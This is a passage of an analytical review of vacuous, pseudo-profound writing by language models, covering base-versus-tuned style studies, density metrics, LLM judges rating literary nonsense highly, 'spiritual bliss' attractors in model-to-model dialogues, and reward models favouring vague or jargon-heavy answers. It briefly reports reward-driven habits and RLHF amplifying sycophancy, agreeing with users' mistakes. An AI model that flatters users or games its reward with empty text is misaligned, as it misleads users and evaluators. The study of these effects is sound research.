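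The base models' writing also differs from human writing. A classifier that adds up the features distinguished base Llama's text from human text about 76% of the time, and Instruct Llama's about 92% of the time. A random forest, which can also use combinations of features, was right 93–94% of the time for the base models and about 95% for the Instruct versions. So the base models are close to human writing on individual features but combine them differently.

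These rates are averages over all six genres. Reinhart and colleagues found that the models did not adjust their style to context as people do, which matters most where dense prose is out of place. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, one that continues text and one tuned for chat. On two of Biber's main dimensions of style, the versions differed mostly in fiction, while journalism and academic writing stayed about the same. (The first version had also been through RLHF, so it was not a true base model.)

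### Is continuation a fair test?

Continuation suits a base model because the model was trained to continue text. Five hundred words of a podcast establish the genre, speakers and subject, so the prompt doesn't need instructions, which the model might treat as more text to continue.

Users rarely ask a tuned model to continue someone else's podcast. In the *Benchmark* study, tuned models tended to summarize the opening, rate it or answer questions in it until the researchers added an instruction to continue. Reinhart and colleagues asked the tuned models for exactly 500 words in the same "style, tone, and diction". If a model still doubles the rate of participial clauses after such a request, the tendency is persistent, but the rate in its ordinary answers could be quite different.

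The base models received only the opening, so the two groups differed in their prompts as well as their training. Prompts can greatly affect style. In *Benchmark*, GPT-3.5 with ChatGPT's long system prompt wrote more like GPT-4 than like itself with a short prompt. Giving the base models the same written request as the tuned ones would show how much of the difference comes from the prompt.

The fiction in the corpus is out of copyright and typically dates from before the 1930s (Reinhart 2025, *Human-AI Parallel Corpus*). Llama probably saw some of these books in pretraining, and if the base model had partly memorized the original continuation, its output would look very human. The tuned models were also told that the text "does not necessarily end" after their 500 words. This was sensible for a study of grammar, but it probably removed many of the closing lines where vacuous profundity is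 most likely.

Continuation is useful for studying vacuity because the human text shows how much of it the genre invites. One opening in the *Benchmark* study comes from a memoir whose author regrets having said "Hope so!" whenever she doubted something would happen. In the original, she then warns that treating hope as less than certain belief "drives the magic of hope further from you". In Llama's continuation, the narrator finds hope "such a powerful concept that I would avoid connecting with it". The continuation from GPT-4.5, a tuned model, calls real hope "brave, grounding, life-giving", then moves on to a husband with a cough and a slight fever.

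All three passages come close to vacuous profundity, and the human one may be the emptiest, because nobody could tell whether the magic of hope had moved further away. The researchers chose the excerpt to illustrate style, so it doesn't show how often models or people write this way. But without the human continuation, a reader might have blamed the models for something common in the genre.

### Dense grammar with little content

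A participial clause at the end of a sentence makes it easy to claim significance. In "The museum reopened on Monday, underscoring the enduring power of memory," the first half reports an event, and the second presents it as proof of something without explaining what it proves. Because the clause has no subject of its own, the writer doesn't have to say who drew the conclusion. Nominalizations can cause the same problem, as when "the preservation of connection" omits who is preserving what.

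The vocabulary shows a similar pattern. GPT-4o used "underscore" 107 times as often as people did and "tapestry" 155 times as often. Reinhart and colleagues suggest that such words may signal a taste for "grandiose, if hollow, summative sentences", but they didn't count those sentences. Llama 3 70B Instruct used "palpable" 47 times as often as people did and "camaraderie" 24 times as often. Neither word is among the ten that its base version overused most, so tuning probably increased their use. GPT-4o's "The camaraderie was palpable" is a cliché, but it clearly means that the people were friendly and anyone could feel it.

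A participial clause can also contain the most important fact in a sentence. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a plane that crashed with a sick child aboard, "killing all on board". A count of participial clauses would not distinguish this one from the one in the line about the museum.

The annotation guide for *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* includes a sentence whose dense grammar hides its lack of content. It begins "In today's fast-paced modern world of cutting-edge technology and innovation", followed by a recommendation to think about "the various factors and elements" behind a "complex and multifaceted issue". Its 33 words include seven adjectives and three coordinated pairs. People use about six such pairs per 1,000 tokens. Yet a reader can't tell what the issue is, which factors matter or why anyone should consider them.

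The sentence "The council closed the bridge on Friday because two cables had snapped" has no descriptive adjectives, nominalizations or coordinated pairs, but a reader learns from its 12 words who did what, when and why. Linguists call writing "informationally dense" when its phrases are tightly packed, even if those phrases contain little information.

### Scoring density

*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* asked 19 people in writing, language research and related fields to define slop, then had three professional copy-editors mark examples in news articles and answers to search queries. One label, density, covers wordy text with little information, including generic statements that "could apply in almost any context". This is close to vacuity, although a generic sentence doesn't have to sound deep.

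The copy-editors applied the label very differently. Between them, two found a density problem in only four of the 55 shared texts, while the third found one in nearly half. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, averaged 0.17. Gwet's AC1 was higher, at 0.55, because it gives more weight to agreement that a rare problem is absent. As with empty rhetoric in *Machine Bullshit*, the disagreement between raters limits how well any automatic measure could do.

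The researchers list two automatic measures of density. The first, the estimate of idea density from parts of speech, fails on their own example. By a raw count, the sentence about today's fast-paced world scores 58% and the one about the bridge scores 42%, so the empty sentence looks denser. (The full method adjusts these counts for certain word sequences.)

The second measure uses GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to estimate the entropy at each token:

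H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that GPT-2 gives to each possible next token. If four tokens are equally likely, H is 2 bits, and if one token is certain, it is 0. The researchers treat a high average as a sign of low density. The opposite reading is at least as natural, because in information theory a token that is hard to predict carries more information. Neither reading isolates vacuity. Random buzzwords and unfamiliar names are both hard to predict, while platitudes and well-known facts are both easy.

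The researchers tested automatic measures by using them to predict whether a copy-editor had called the whole text slop, a broader judgment than density. The best set of features described only sentence structure. With these features, a randomly chosen slop text scored higher than a randomly chosen other text 64–68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Language models did no better as judges. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini called 3–8% of the texts slop, while the copy-editors called about a third slop, and the models' agreement with people was close to chance. But when the researchers asked GPT-5 to look only for density problems, it found at least one in every article, while people found them in 32%. In its explanations, o3-mini, which also judged empty rhetoric in *Machine Bullshit*, mostly cited density and often missed the problems with relevance, coherence and tone that people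 noticed.

The human density label is probably the best of these proxies for vacuity, with several raters per passage and a separate question about whether the passage sounds deep. Sentence structure could help researchers find passages worth rating, but using it as a score to compare base and tuned models would be risky. Suppose a base model writes 17 participial clauses in 10,000 tokens and its tuned version writes 44, roughly the rates for Llama 3 70B. If five of the clauses are empty in each case, a score that counts participial clauses rises by a factor of 2.6 although the amount of empty text hasn't changed.

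### Missing names and dates

Gude and colleagues come closer to studying content by examining which grammatical constructions models avoid. They gave models the headline and first three words of *New York Times* articles, had them write the opening paragraph and analyzed the results with a detailed computer grammar of English. The older models, released before October 2023, were base versions of LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral. The newer ones were tuned models, including Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o.

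The newer models used fewer names, dates and measurements and more modifiers, participial phrases and coordinated nouns, which Gude and colleagues think "add volume to the output but not necessarily content". Their sentences were also longer, at about 22–29 tokens compared with 18–20. One would expect these differences if tuning made news writing emptier.

However, the models differ in age, size and pretraining data as well as tuning, and only the newer ones received written instructions to act as a journalist. Any of these differences could explain the result, but changes in news writing don't, because the human articles had hardly changed between the two periods.

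The missing details may also have been false. A headline rarely includes everything a reporter would know, so a model that supplies a date or a name often has to invent it. Gude and colleagues suggest that newer models are more careful about factual errors. If so, tuning could make the text more accurate but emptier by replacing specific falsehoods with vague padding.

### When the text says too much at once

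Text from tuned models can also be hard to read because it leaves words out. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) counted features that slow readers down, such as rare word combinations and stacks of nouns. They translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which roughly preserves the meaning but replaces unusual wording with more common words. If a feature became rarer after translation, the model had probably used it where a plainer alternative existed. For rare word combinations, this effect was larger in Olmo 3's Instruct model than in its base model, and largest in its Think model.

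Clark and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks encourages compression, because it rewards correct answers whether or not people can easily read them. To test this, they trained a small Qwen model to turn structured data into sentences, with a penalty for length. The model learned to drop optional words such as "that", even in some constructions it wasn't trained on. Without a constraint keeping it close to the original model, it used the shorter form more than 98% of the time in the "that" constructions it was trained on. The experiment shows that a length penalty can compress prose, but it doesn't establish that this happened to Olmo.

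Compressed writing can resemble vacuous profundity. The chats that Clark and colleagues collected include the line "The whole conversation is eating its own tail." This is a short way of saying that a discussion is circular when it follows an argument that keeps returning to the same point, but its meaning would be unclear at the end of a letter of condolence.

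## Pseudo-literary and mystical text from tuned models

The clearest examples of vacuous profundity in models' own writing come from short stories and from long conversations between two copies of a chatbot. In related tests, OpenAI's models rated literary nonsense highly. All these models were tuned, and nobody seems to have run the same tests on their base versions. The examples are good evidence that tuned models write this way, but without that comparison it is hard to tell why.

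### Images that sound literary

In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a story by an unreleased model trained for creative writing. He had asked the model for a metafictional story about AI and grief, one that draws attention to its being a story. The blogger nostalgebraist gave a similar prompt to R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In his essay *Hydrogen Jukeboxes* (2025), he argued that the two models shared a style, and he catalogued its recurring features.

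The main habit is the "eyeball kick", the poet Allen Ginsberg's term for a flashy image that catches the reader's attention at once. Many join something abstract to something physical, such as laughter in a jar. As Scott Alexander recounts in *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* (2026), nostalgebraist and another writer, Coagulopath, also noticed that the models favor a small stock of words, including "shadow", "echo", "whisper" and "heartbeat". The habits persisted across topics and even under instructions to imitate a particular author.

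A sentence can have all these traits and still be meaningful. The narrator of OpenAI's story is a language model. When a grieving woman asks it whether things get better, it answers that grief becomes part of your skin. In the passage reprinted in *advances in ai creative writing* (2025), the narrator explains that it said this because "a hundred thousand voices agreed", and calls itself "a democracy of ghosts". Here the phrase clearly means that absent people, many of them dead, settled the answer by majority. It comes from Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pnin* (1957).

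The narrator's description of the woman as "bruised silence" is harder to defend. It suggests that she is hurt and says little, but she has been typing questions for months. The narrator compares each question to a stone dropped into a well and calls each response "the echo distorted by depth". This implies that the model returns a distorted version of what she said, yet its answer about skin doesn't echo her question at all. The narrator also never explains what the depth is.

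The emptiest line that Alexander quotes has the narrator introduce absence and latency "like characters who drink tea in empty kitchens". Latency is the delay before a computer responds, and the tea explains neither it nor absence. (A kitchen with people drinking tea in it also isn't empty.)

The jar of laughter comes from a story in which the jar breaks and the sound spreads over the floorboards. The sentence is overwritten but not vacuous, because it describes an event if people in that story can keep sounds in jars. Alexander also defends "emotions dyed and draped over sentences", which continues a metaphor about cloth and means that the story's feelings are decoration. He seems to have invented his example of a meaningless line, which describes lips as "the whispering echo of a granite conundrum".

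Counting eyeball kicks would therefore overstate how much of this fiction is vacuous. Critics also chose these lines because they were striking, so the lines can't show how often either model writes an empty line.

### Why two models might share a style

Nostalgebraist guesses that both companies optimized naively for literary quality, and that such optimization produces this style. Alexander suggests that raters with little training read quickly, so a line like the one about the granite conundrum might sound literary for the half-second before they notice that it means nothing. A model trained to impress them can learn a few dozen impressive words and a template for combining them, which is much easier than learning to write well. He thinks both models probably went through RLHF, though OpenAI has published little about how it trained its model.

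If this is right, preference tuning is at least partly the cause. But human writing could also be the common source. Alexander quotes a Kenyan writer who says ChatGPT writes like people who went to school with him. Their exam essays had to open with a proverb or a powerful statement, and pupils memorized lists of "wow words". Alexander attributes both styles to the same pressure to impress. However, a base model also has plenty of prose like this to learn from before anyone tunes it.

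A third possibility is that one or both models learned the style from the output of earlier chatbots. The prompt may also have contributed, because a request for metafiction about AI and grief would lead many writers to write about ghosts and echoes. But the prompt can't explain habits that persist in stories about other subjects.

OpenAI traced another odd habit, its GPT-5 models' repeated mentions of goblins, to a reward for playful language in an optional "Nerdy" personality. According to BestHub's *Why GPT‑5 Models Keep Talking About Goblins*, the reward favored metaphors about monsters, which then spread to ordinary answers. ET Weekly reports that Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

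This makes it more plausible that a reward could also spread empty metaphors. But mentions of goblins are easy to count, and OpenAI could compare personalities and inspect its own reward signals. Nobody outside the companies has such records for the stories about grief.

### High marks for nonsense

In August 2025, Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, argued that GPT-5's fiction was full of incoherent metaphors. He suspected that OpenAI had optimized the model to write text that other language models would rate highly, whether or not people found it coherent.

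Heilig later tested the models as judges of literary quality, as AFP described in The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026). He started with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then rewrote them in increasingly far-fetched ways, adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. Models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 rated each version out of ten.

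The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with their reasoning switched on. One of the most extreme versions includes the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum" (the eschaton is the end of the world), which closely resembles the randomly generated sentences in the psychology experiments. AFP's report gives no scores, so the size of the effect is unclear.

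The result also depends on the comparison passage. A model could overrate the nonsense, placing it above three flat sentences about a man in the rain, and still rate good prose higher than both. Passages by skilled human writers, with equally unusual vocabulary, would show whether the models can tell good writing from bad. The task also asked about literary quality, not meaning. A model might score a passage highly for its unusual imagery but still classify it as meaningless if asked, so meaning would need a separate question.

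Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, told AFP that the nonsense can "short circuit" a model's judgment, but he doubted that people are very different. Evidence from psychology partly supports him. Participants in research by Pennycook and colleagues also rated nonsense above plain truths, though they rated motivational quotations higher still.

Readers of poetry don't always expect it to make sense. In a Czech experiment reported in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), readers gave modern poems by people an average of 1.61 for making sense and nonsense poems by people 1.71, which wasn't a significant difference. Nonsense poems by a language model seemed to make more sense than either. So a critic who rates a poem highly despite finding it baffling may be following an ordinary human convention.

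Literary judges can also be generous. *LLMs Are Revealing How Low the Bar Is* (2026) discusses a story that won an award for its "lyrical precision", although the critic found it full of nonsensical metaphors. He suspects that a language model wrote it, but notes that people write incoherent metaphors too. The case is relevant to Shevlin's point regardless of who or what wrote the story, because the judges were people.

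A model can grade millions of answers during another model's training, which people don't do. Heilig warns that when companies use models to judge other models, a preference for nonsense could pass from one version to the next. Whether that preference would also grow probably depends on the training method, since the planted traits in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* often grew under DPO but rarely under SFT.

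Two other observations complicate Heilig's results. Adding nonsense to an argument could raise or lower GPT's assessment of it, so the models don't rate nonsense highly in every context. Heilig also noticed that GPT had begun to call some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", which he took as a sign that OpenAI had adjusted the models after his first study. If so, anyone repeating the test would need new phrases, because a model could recognize the old ones without having become better at judging text.

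### Dialogues that drift into bliss

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported that two copies of the model talking to each other tended to end up in what it called a "spiritual bliss" attractor. (An attractor is a state that a process tends to settle into from many starting points.) According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), the copies usually discuss philosophy, then thank each other profusely, and finally exchange little but symbols. This happened in more than 90% of the conversations.

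Earlier users had needed to steer Claude towards spiritual themes, which *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes doing with "modest coaxing". Kyle Fish, who studies model welfare at Anthropic, said in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that he had expected the bliss state to require much more steering. Anthropic even saw it in about 13% of automated tests that gave Claude a specific task or role.

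Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, tested seven models from six developers. Two copies of each model exchanged 60 messages in a conversation that opened with "Hello!". Their instructions gave them "complete freedom to explore any topic, idea, or direction that calls to you". A judge model then placed each dialogue in one of six phases. The last two, "spiritual/meditative convergence" and "symbolic compression", counted as bliss.

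Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually reached bliss in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't. Excluding Haiku, 21 of the 30 dialogues ended in bliss.

The published excerpts include clear examples of vacuous profundity. Near the end of one dialogue, DeepSeek declares that a truth "needs no holder". This truth is the definite fact that the two speakers met, but it isn't clear what holding it would involve. The line fails Cohen's test of adding or removing a "not", because "This truth needs a holder" would sound just as wise. Gemini's "The drift is absolute, yet the direction is set" would also sound as wise with "not set" in place of "set".

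Grok's sample dialogue is just as repetitive but not vacuous, because a reader can tell what each message means. The two copies invent a lawsuit over a flood and keep announcing the next hearing, with dates and a docket number.

The phase labels are only a rough guide to vacuity. The label for the final phase depends on surface features such as compressed prose and repeated words, which also appear when two speakers keep saying goodbye. Lopez-Sola and colleagues corrected for this by requiring signs of the later phases before the repetition began. Even so, a dialogue can count as bliss if the copies exchange thanks and silence without claiming any insight. Counting vacuous profundity would require judging the individual messages.

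### A small bias, repeated many times

In *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025), Alexander attributes the drift to a small bias that is repeatedly amplified. If Claude leans slightly towards talk of consciousness and bliss, each copy responds to a message that already leans that way and takes it a little further. If each message were 5% more mystical than the one before, nobody would notice the difference between neighboring messages, but the 60th would be about 18 times as mystical as the first.

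This would explain how a model can give sensible answers to ordinary questions and still end up writing about silence. It also means that the model writes this way much less often in single answers than the dialogues suggest. The explanation works equally well whether the bias comes from human text or from post-training.

The direction of the drift varies between models. Ko and Geiping had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics and compared the embeddings of their last messages. For each model, they divided the average squared distance to the nearest other model's embeddings by the spread of its own. They took a score above 1 as a sign of separation, and all the scores were between 1.5 and 4.1.

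However, this score can never be below 1. The average squared distance between two sets of points equals the spread of the first, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centers. Even two models with equal spreads and the same center would score 2. The plots show fairly distinct clusters, so the models probably end up in different places, but this score doesn't establish that.

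Models also tend to write about particular subjects outside conversation. Together AI's *What do LLMs think when you don't tell them what to think* (2026) gave models minimal prompts with no topic. DeepSeek models often wrote religious text, Llama models tended towards literature, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS tended towards programming and math. Qwen models often wrote multiple-choice questions, yet Qwen3 235B reached bliss in dialogue, so a model's usual subjects don't reliably predict where its conversations end.

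The opening message also matters. All five DeepSeek V4 Flash dialogues that Lopez-Sola and colleagues started with "Hello!" ended in bliss, but none of the three that opened with an arithmetic problem did, even though the instructions were the same. Those instructions invited the model to explore whatever "calls to you", which may have encouraged spiritual talk but wasn't enough on its own to produce bliss.

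Models from four developers reach a similar state, but this is weak evidence about its origin. They could all have learned it from the same human writing about meditation, from similar tuning towards warmth and agreement, or from one another's output. Comparing the two Claude models is more informative. Sonnet 4.5 reached bliss and Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't, although their pretraining data probably overlap a good deal. This suggests that something besides pretraining data matters, though it could be the models' difference in size.

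### Following Olmo through training

The only study that looked at intermediate checkpoints is *models have some pretty funny attractor states* (aryaj, Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong. The researchers had copies of many models talk for 30 turns after five different open-ended invitations. GPT-5.2 tended to design frameworks and procedures, while another model produced the pseudo-profound line "The exchange is experiencing itself through us."

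The post also describes conversations between copies of the same checkpoint of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model. After SFT, copies of the Instruct model traded polite offers of help and were repeating them word for word by the 11th turn at the latest. After DPO, the conversations included coding tutorials and a fantasy story. Early reinforcement learning checkpoints of the Think model discussed physics and gene editing. By step 2,300, four of the five conversations had turned into what the post calls "pure zen", with messages like "(Just being. Together.)".

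In a comment, aryaj suggests that long conversations push a model so far from its usual input that its assistant training loses its effect and it behaves like its base model again. But the early SFT checkpoints, which had changed least from the base model, mainly repeated assistant phrases and safety policies, and the zen language appeared late. This slightly favors the view that post-training created or amplified the habit, since one might expect a leftover from pretraining to appear mostly in the early checkpoints.

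The evidence is thin, though. The rate at step 2,300 comes from four out of five conversations, so the true rate could be as low as 28% at the 95% confidence level. The released Olmo models had no single characteristic end state, so the trend may not have lasted. It would also be surprising for reinforcement learning to have this effect, since it barely changed the stories written by Karouzos and colleagues' RL-Zero models. But those models had skipped SFT and DPO, and they weren't talking to copies of themselves.

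The list of runs includes no base model, and its earliest checkpoint is from 1,000 steps into SFT. The theory that models return to base behavior therefore remains untested, even though the Allen Institute publishes the base models.

Repetition is a poor guide to vacuity in these transcripts too. One reader of the post measured repetition by compressing them. GPT-5.2's transcripts shrank by a factor of about 11 or 12 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 10 or 11, so the two were almost equally repetitive, although GPT-5.2 designs procedures and Sonnet drifts into expressions of bliss. Some of the Olmo SFT transcripts shrank by a factor of more than 50, mostly because of repeated pleasantries.

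### The one base model in these studies

Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested one base model, Llama 3.1 70B, on a questionnaire and a set of harmful requests, but not in dialogue. The questionnaire measures how much people agree with 18 statements about the world, including "What happens in the world is meant to happen". The base model scored within the human range for seeing the world as good, safe and "alive", meaning animate and purposeful. The tuned version scored significantly lower on all three.

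The tuned version agrees less than the base model that the world has a purpose, whereas one would expect it to agree more if tuning generally made models mystical. But the base model's answers are hard to interpret. Scores run from 0 to 5, so random answers would average 2.5 on every scale. That is within one standard deviation of the human average for "safe" and "alive", and just outside that range for "good", so a base model that barely understood the task could score rather like a human. Agreeing with a statement about purpose is also different from writing mystical prose.

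### What the missing controls would require

R1 would be the easiest case to check because DeepSeek has published R1's base model. Both models could continue the openings of the same published short stories instead of answering Altman's request. Readers would then try to paraphrase each striking image plainly, using the rest of the story as context, in both the models' continuations and the human originals.

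If the base model wrote empty images about as often as the human authors, and R1 wrote far more, that would support the idea that tuning amplifies them. If both models wrote them at the human rate, the style that nostalgebraist noticed would come more from the prompt than from tuning. OpenAI never released its story model, so it can't be compared in this way.

To run Heilig's tests on base models, researchers would need OpenAI to provide the base versions of its GPT-5 models. They could use an open family instead, but they would first have to check that its tuned version overrates the nonsense. A base model's marks out of ten would mean little, for the same reasons as its ratings of profundity. It would be better to place each passage in a mock review and compare how probable "brilliant" and "incoherent" are as the next word. The passages should include good prose as well as nonsense and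 plain sentences.

The dialogues are the hardest to adapt because a base model has no built-in turns. Researchers could format the conversation as a transcript between two speakers and have the base model write both parts. The result could depend heavily on how the speakers are labeled, since a transcript between two AIs might evoke science fiction and one between two friends might evoke small talk. Researchers would also have to count repetitive loops separately from bliss.

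Giving the base model the first 20 messages of a dialogue that later reached bliss would avoid the awkward start. If the base model continued towards bliss, training on human text would be enough to sustain the drift once it had begun. If it moved to other subjects while the tuned model became more mystical, post-training would be the more likely cause. The base model should predate May 2025, because articles quoting Claude's dialogues have been online since then, and a newer model could have learned to imitate them.

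## Reward models that prefer vague and jargon-heavy answers

If reward models give vacuous answers high scores, preference tuning should make those answers more common. Heilig found that OpenAI's chatbots rated literary nonsense highly, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company ever used such ratings as a reward. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested reward models that anyone can use for RLHF. The reward models' preferences differed from people's more than half the time, both for vague answers and for answers full of jargon. The study did not train any language models with these rewards, so their effect on a model's writing can only be inferred from theory.

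### Adding one fault at a time

Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, rewrite each answer to add the feature, and then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions, so any traces of GPT-4o's editing should appear in both.

One question asks about the health benefits of exercise. A specific answer is that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague version is "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being." The jargon version of another answer uses "hemodynamic homeostasis" for healthy blood pressure.

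The four reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and came from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families. Their developers had trained all four on the same preference dataset, Skywork. Three chatbots also compared the answers as LLM judges. Three people judged each pair, and the majority view counted as the human preference.

The study uses two measures. For pair i, let mᵢ be 1 if the model prefers the version with the added feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let hᵢ be the same for the human majority. Over N pairs,

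skew = (1/N) Σ mᵢ and miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|.

Skew is how often the model prefers the altered version, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with people. Suppose a model prefers the vague answer in six of ten pairs and people prefer it in two. Skew is then 60%, and miscalibration is 40% if the model also chose the vague answer in both of those pairs, or 80% if it did so in neither.

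### How far the reward models differ from people

The reward models disagreed with people on an average of 39.4% of pairs across the five features, and on more than 50% for vagueness and jargon. They preferred the vague version about 61% of the time. They preferred the jargon version 47.5% of the time, while people preferred it 20.9% of the time. The LLM judges also preferred vague answers more often than people did.

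For jargon, the preference rates are better evidence than the disagreement rate. They show that people clearly tended to reject jargon, while the reward models didn't. A model that chose jargon 47.5% of the time, regardless of what people preferred, would disagree with them on 48.5% of pairs. People also agreed with one another about jargon only slightly more than they would by chance. The study scores a unanimous vote as 100% agreement and a two-to-one vote as 67%, so three people choosing at random would score 71–75%, depending on how often they called a tie. The actual score was 77.3%.

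Agreement was higher for vagueness, at 85.7%, but all three raters were study authors, chosen because most of the questions were about research on language processing. They presumably knew what the study was testing and could recognize a deliberately vague answer.

The reward models' apparent preference for vagueness could partly be a preference for lists. In the paper's main example, the vague answer is a list of eight headings, such as "Data Utilization", while the specific answer is in prose. The reward models preferred list formatting in 89.5% of the pairs that tested it.

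### Where the preference comes from

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the same features in 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork data. When only one answer contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. This is a slight preference, and if there were 500 such pairs, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. The answers with jargon may also have been better in other respects.

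Across all five features, a feature's presence in the rewritten pairs correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. On average, then, the features made an answer more attractive to the models and slightly less attractive to people. This difference in sign matters more than the difference in size, which Bharadwaj and colleagues describe by calling the features nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's.

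People rejected jargon in the experiment, although the training data slightly favored it. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) suggested that complex language can make a writer seem knowledgeable and the content seem true. Jargon could have this effect when two answers differ in many ways. When it is the only difference, as in the rewritten pairs, raters are more likely to notice it and mark it down.

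Pretraining can also influence a reward model, because developers usually build reward models from existing language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma favored systematically different values. The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on the same preference data. A habit that spreads during preference tuning could therefore come partly from the reward model's pretraining.

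### Teaching reward models to mark vagueness down

As a remedy, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer was vague and had GPT-4o make the rejected answer vague. They then trained the reward models further on 1,000 such pairs, so that a vague answer always lost. They did the same for the other features. The changes, in percentage points, were:

| Feature | Skew | Miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
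|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Agreement with the user | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List formatting | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The reward models clearly improved only on vagueness and jargon, the features closest to vacuous profundity. Their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. However, the same GPT-4o instructions produced the vague answers for both training and testing, so the reward models may have learned to recognize that particular kind of vagueness, which mentions many topics briefly. None of the tests included a closing aphorism, which is usually about one thing.

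The study shows that a reward model can favor uninformative text more than people do. It could therefore encourage vagueness even though human readers of the same answers would choose the specific version. In *Machine Bullshit*, by contrast, the simulated customers were more satisfied with the assistants that used more empty rhetoric.

### From a reward to a habit

The effect of such a reward on a model's writing follows from the goal of RLHF. For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability of answer y before preference tuning, π(y) its probability afterwards and r(y) its reward. Training tries to maximize

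Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

The first term is the average reward. The sum in the second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probabilities have moved, and β sets how heavily that movement counts against the model. Setting the derivative for each π(y) to zero, while keeping the total probability at 1, gives the optimum. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof that it is

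π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β).

DPO aims at the same optimum.

Now suppose that vacuous answers get a bonus of d and that rewards are otherwise distributed in the same way for vacuous and other answers. The odds of a vacuous answer, meaning its probability divided by the probability of any other answer, then change by a simple factor:

odds after tuning = odds before tuning × exp(d / β).

If 5% of answers are vacuous before tuning, the odds are 0.053. With d/β = 2, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4 to 0.389, a rate of 28%. If the rate before tuning is zero, it stays at zero however large the bonus is.

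This supports, with some limits, the view that preference tuning amplifies existing behavior rather than creating it. The starting point π₀ is normally the model after SFT, so the formula doesn't show whether the initial 5% came from pretraining or SFT. Language models also give every answer some probability, so the rate is never exactly zero. With d/β = 10, a rate of one in a million would become about 2%, which would look like new behavior to anyone testing the model. But in practice, reinforcement learning uses answers that the model produces, and one that rare would probably never come up.

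Real rewards also vary from one vacuous answer to another. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived the exact change for any trait. The odds of the trait are multiplied by the average of exp(r/β) over answers with it, divided by the same average over answers without it. Because the exponential gives high rewards more weight, a few highly rewarded answers can outweigh many with low rewards. Suppose plain answers all get a reward of 0, while 90% of vacuous answers get −1 and 10% get 3. Vacuous answers have a lower average reward than plain ones, at −0.6, but with β = 1 their odds still increase by a factor of 2.3, which raises a 5% rate to 11%.

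Skew measures how often the vague answer wins but not by how much, so a skew of 61% is not enough to predict what a trained model would write. If the vague answer wins 61 of 100 pairs by 0.1 each and loses the other 39 by 2 each, its reward is on average 0.72 lower than the other answer's.

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on answers that agree with a user's mistake. For each prompt, they used reward models to score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others. They didn't test vacuous text, but the same theory applies to it.

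The formula predicts the direction of a change better than its size. Under the usual model of preferences, choosing an answer 54.4% of the time corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.18. If that whole difference were a bonus for jargon, a jargon rate of 5% would rise to 23% with β = 0.1. It would rise to 99.7% with β = 0.02, the value that *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) used in an experiment. Developers usually stop training well before a model reaches the optimum that the formula describes.

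### Dividing the blame

It's tempting to ask what percentage of a model's vacuous answers comes from pretraining and what percentage from preference tuning. The odds formula shows why this has no single answer. Suppose that 0.5% of a model's answers would be vacuous without either a habit learned from human text or a bonus during tuning. The habit alone raises the rate to 5%, and the bonus again has d/β = 2:

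| | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No habit from human text | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| Habit from human text | 5.0% | 28.0% |

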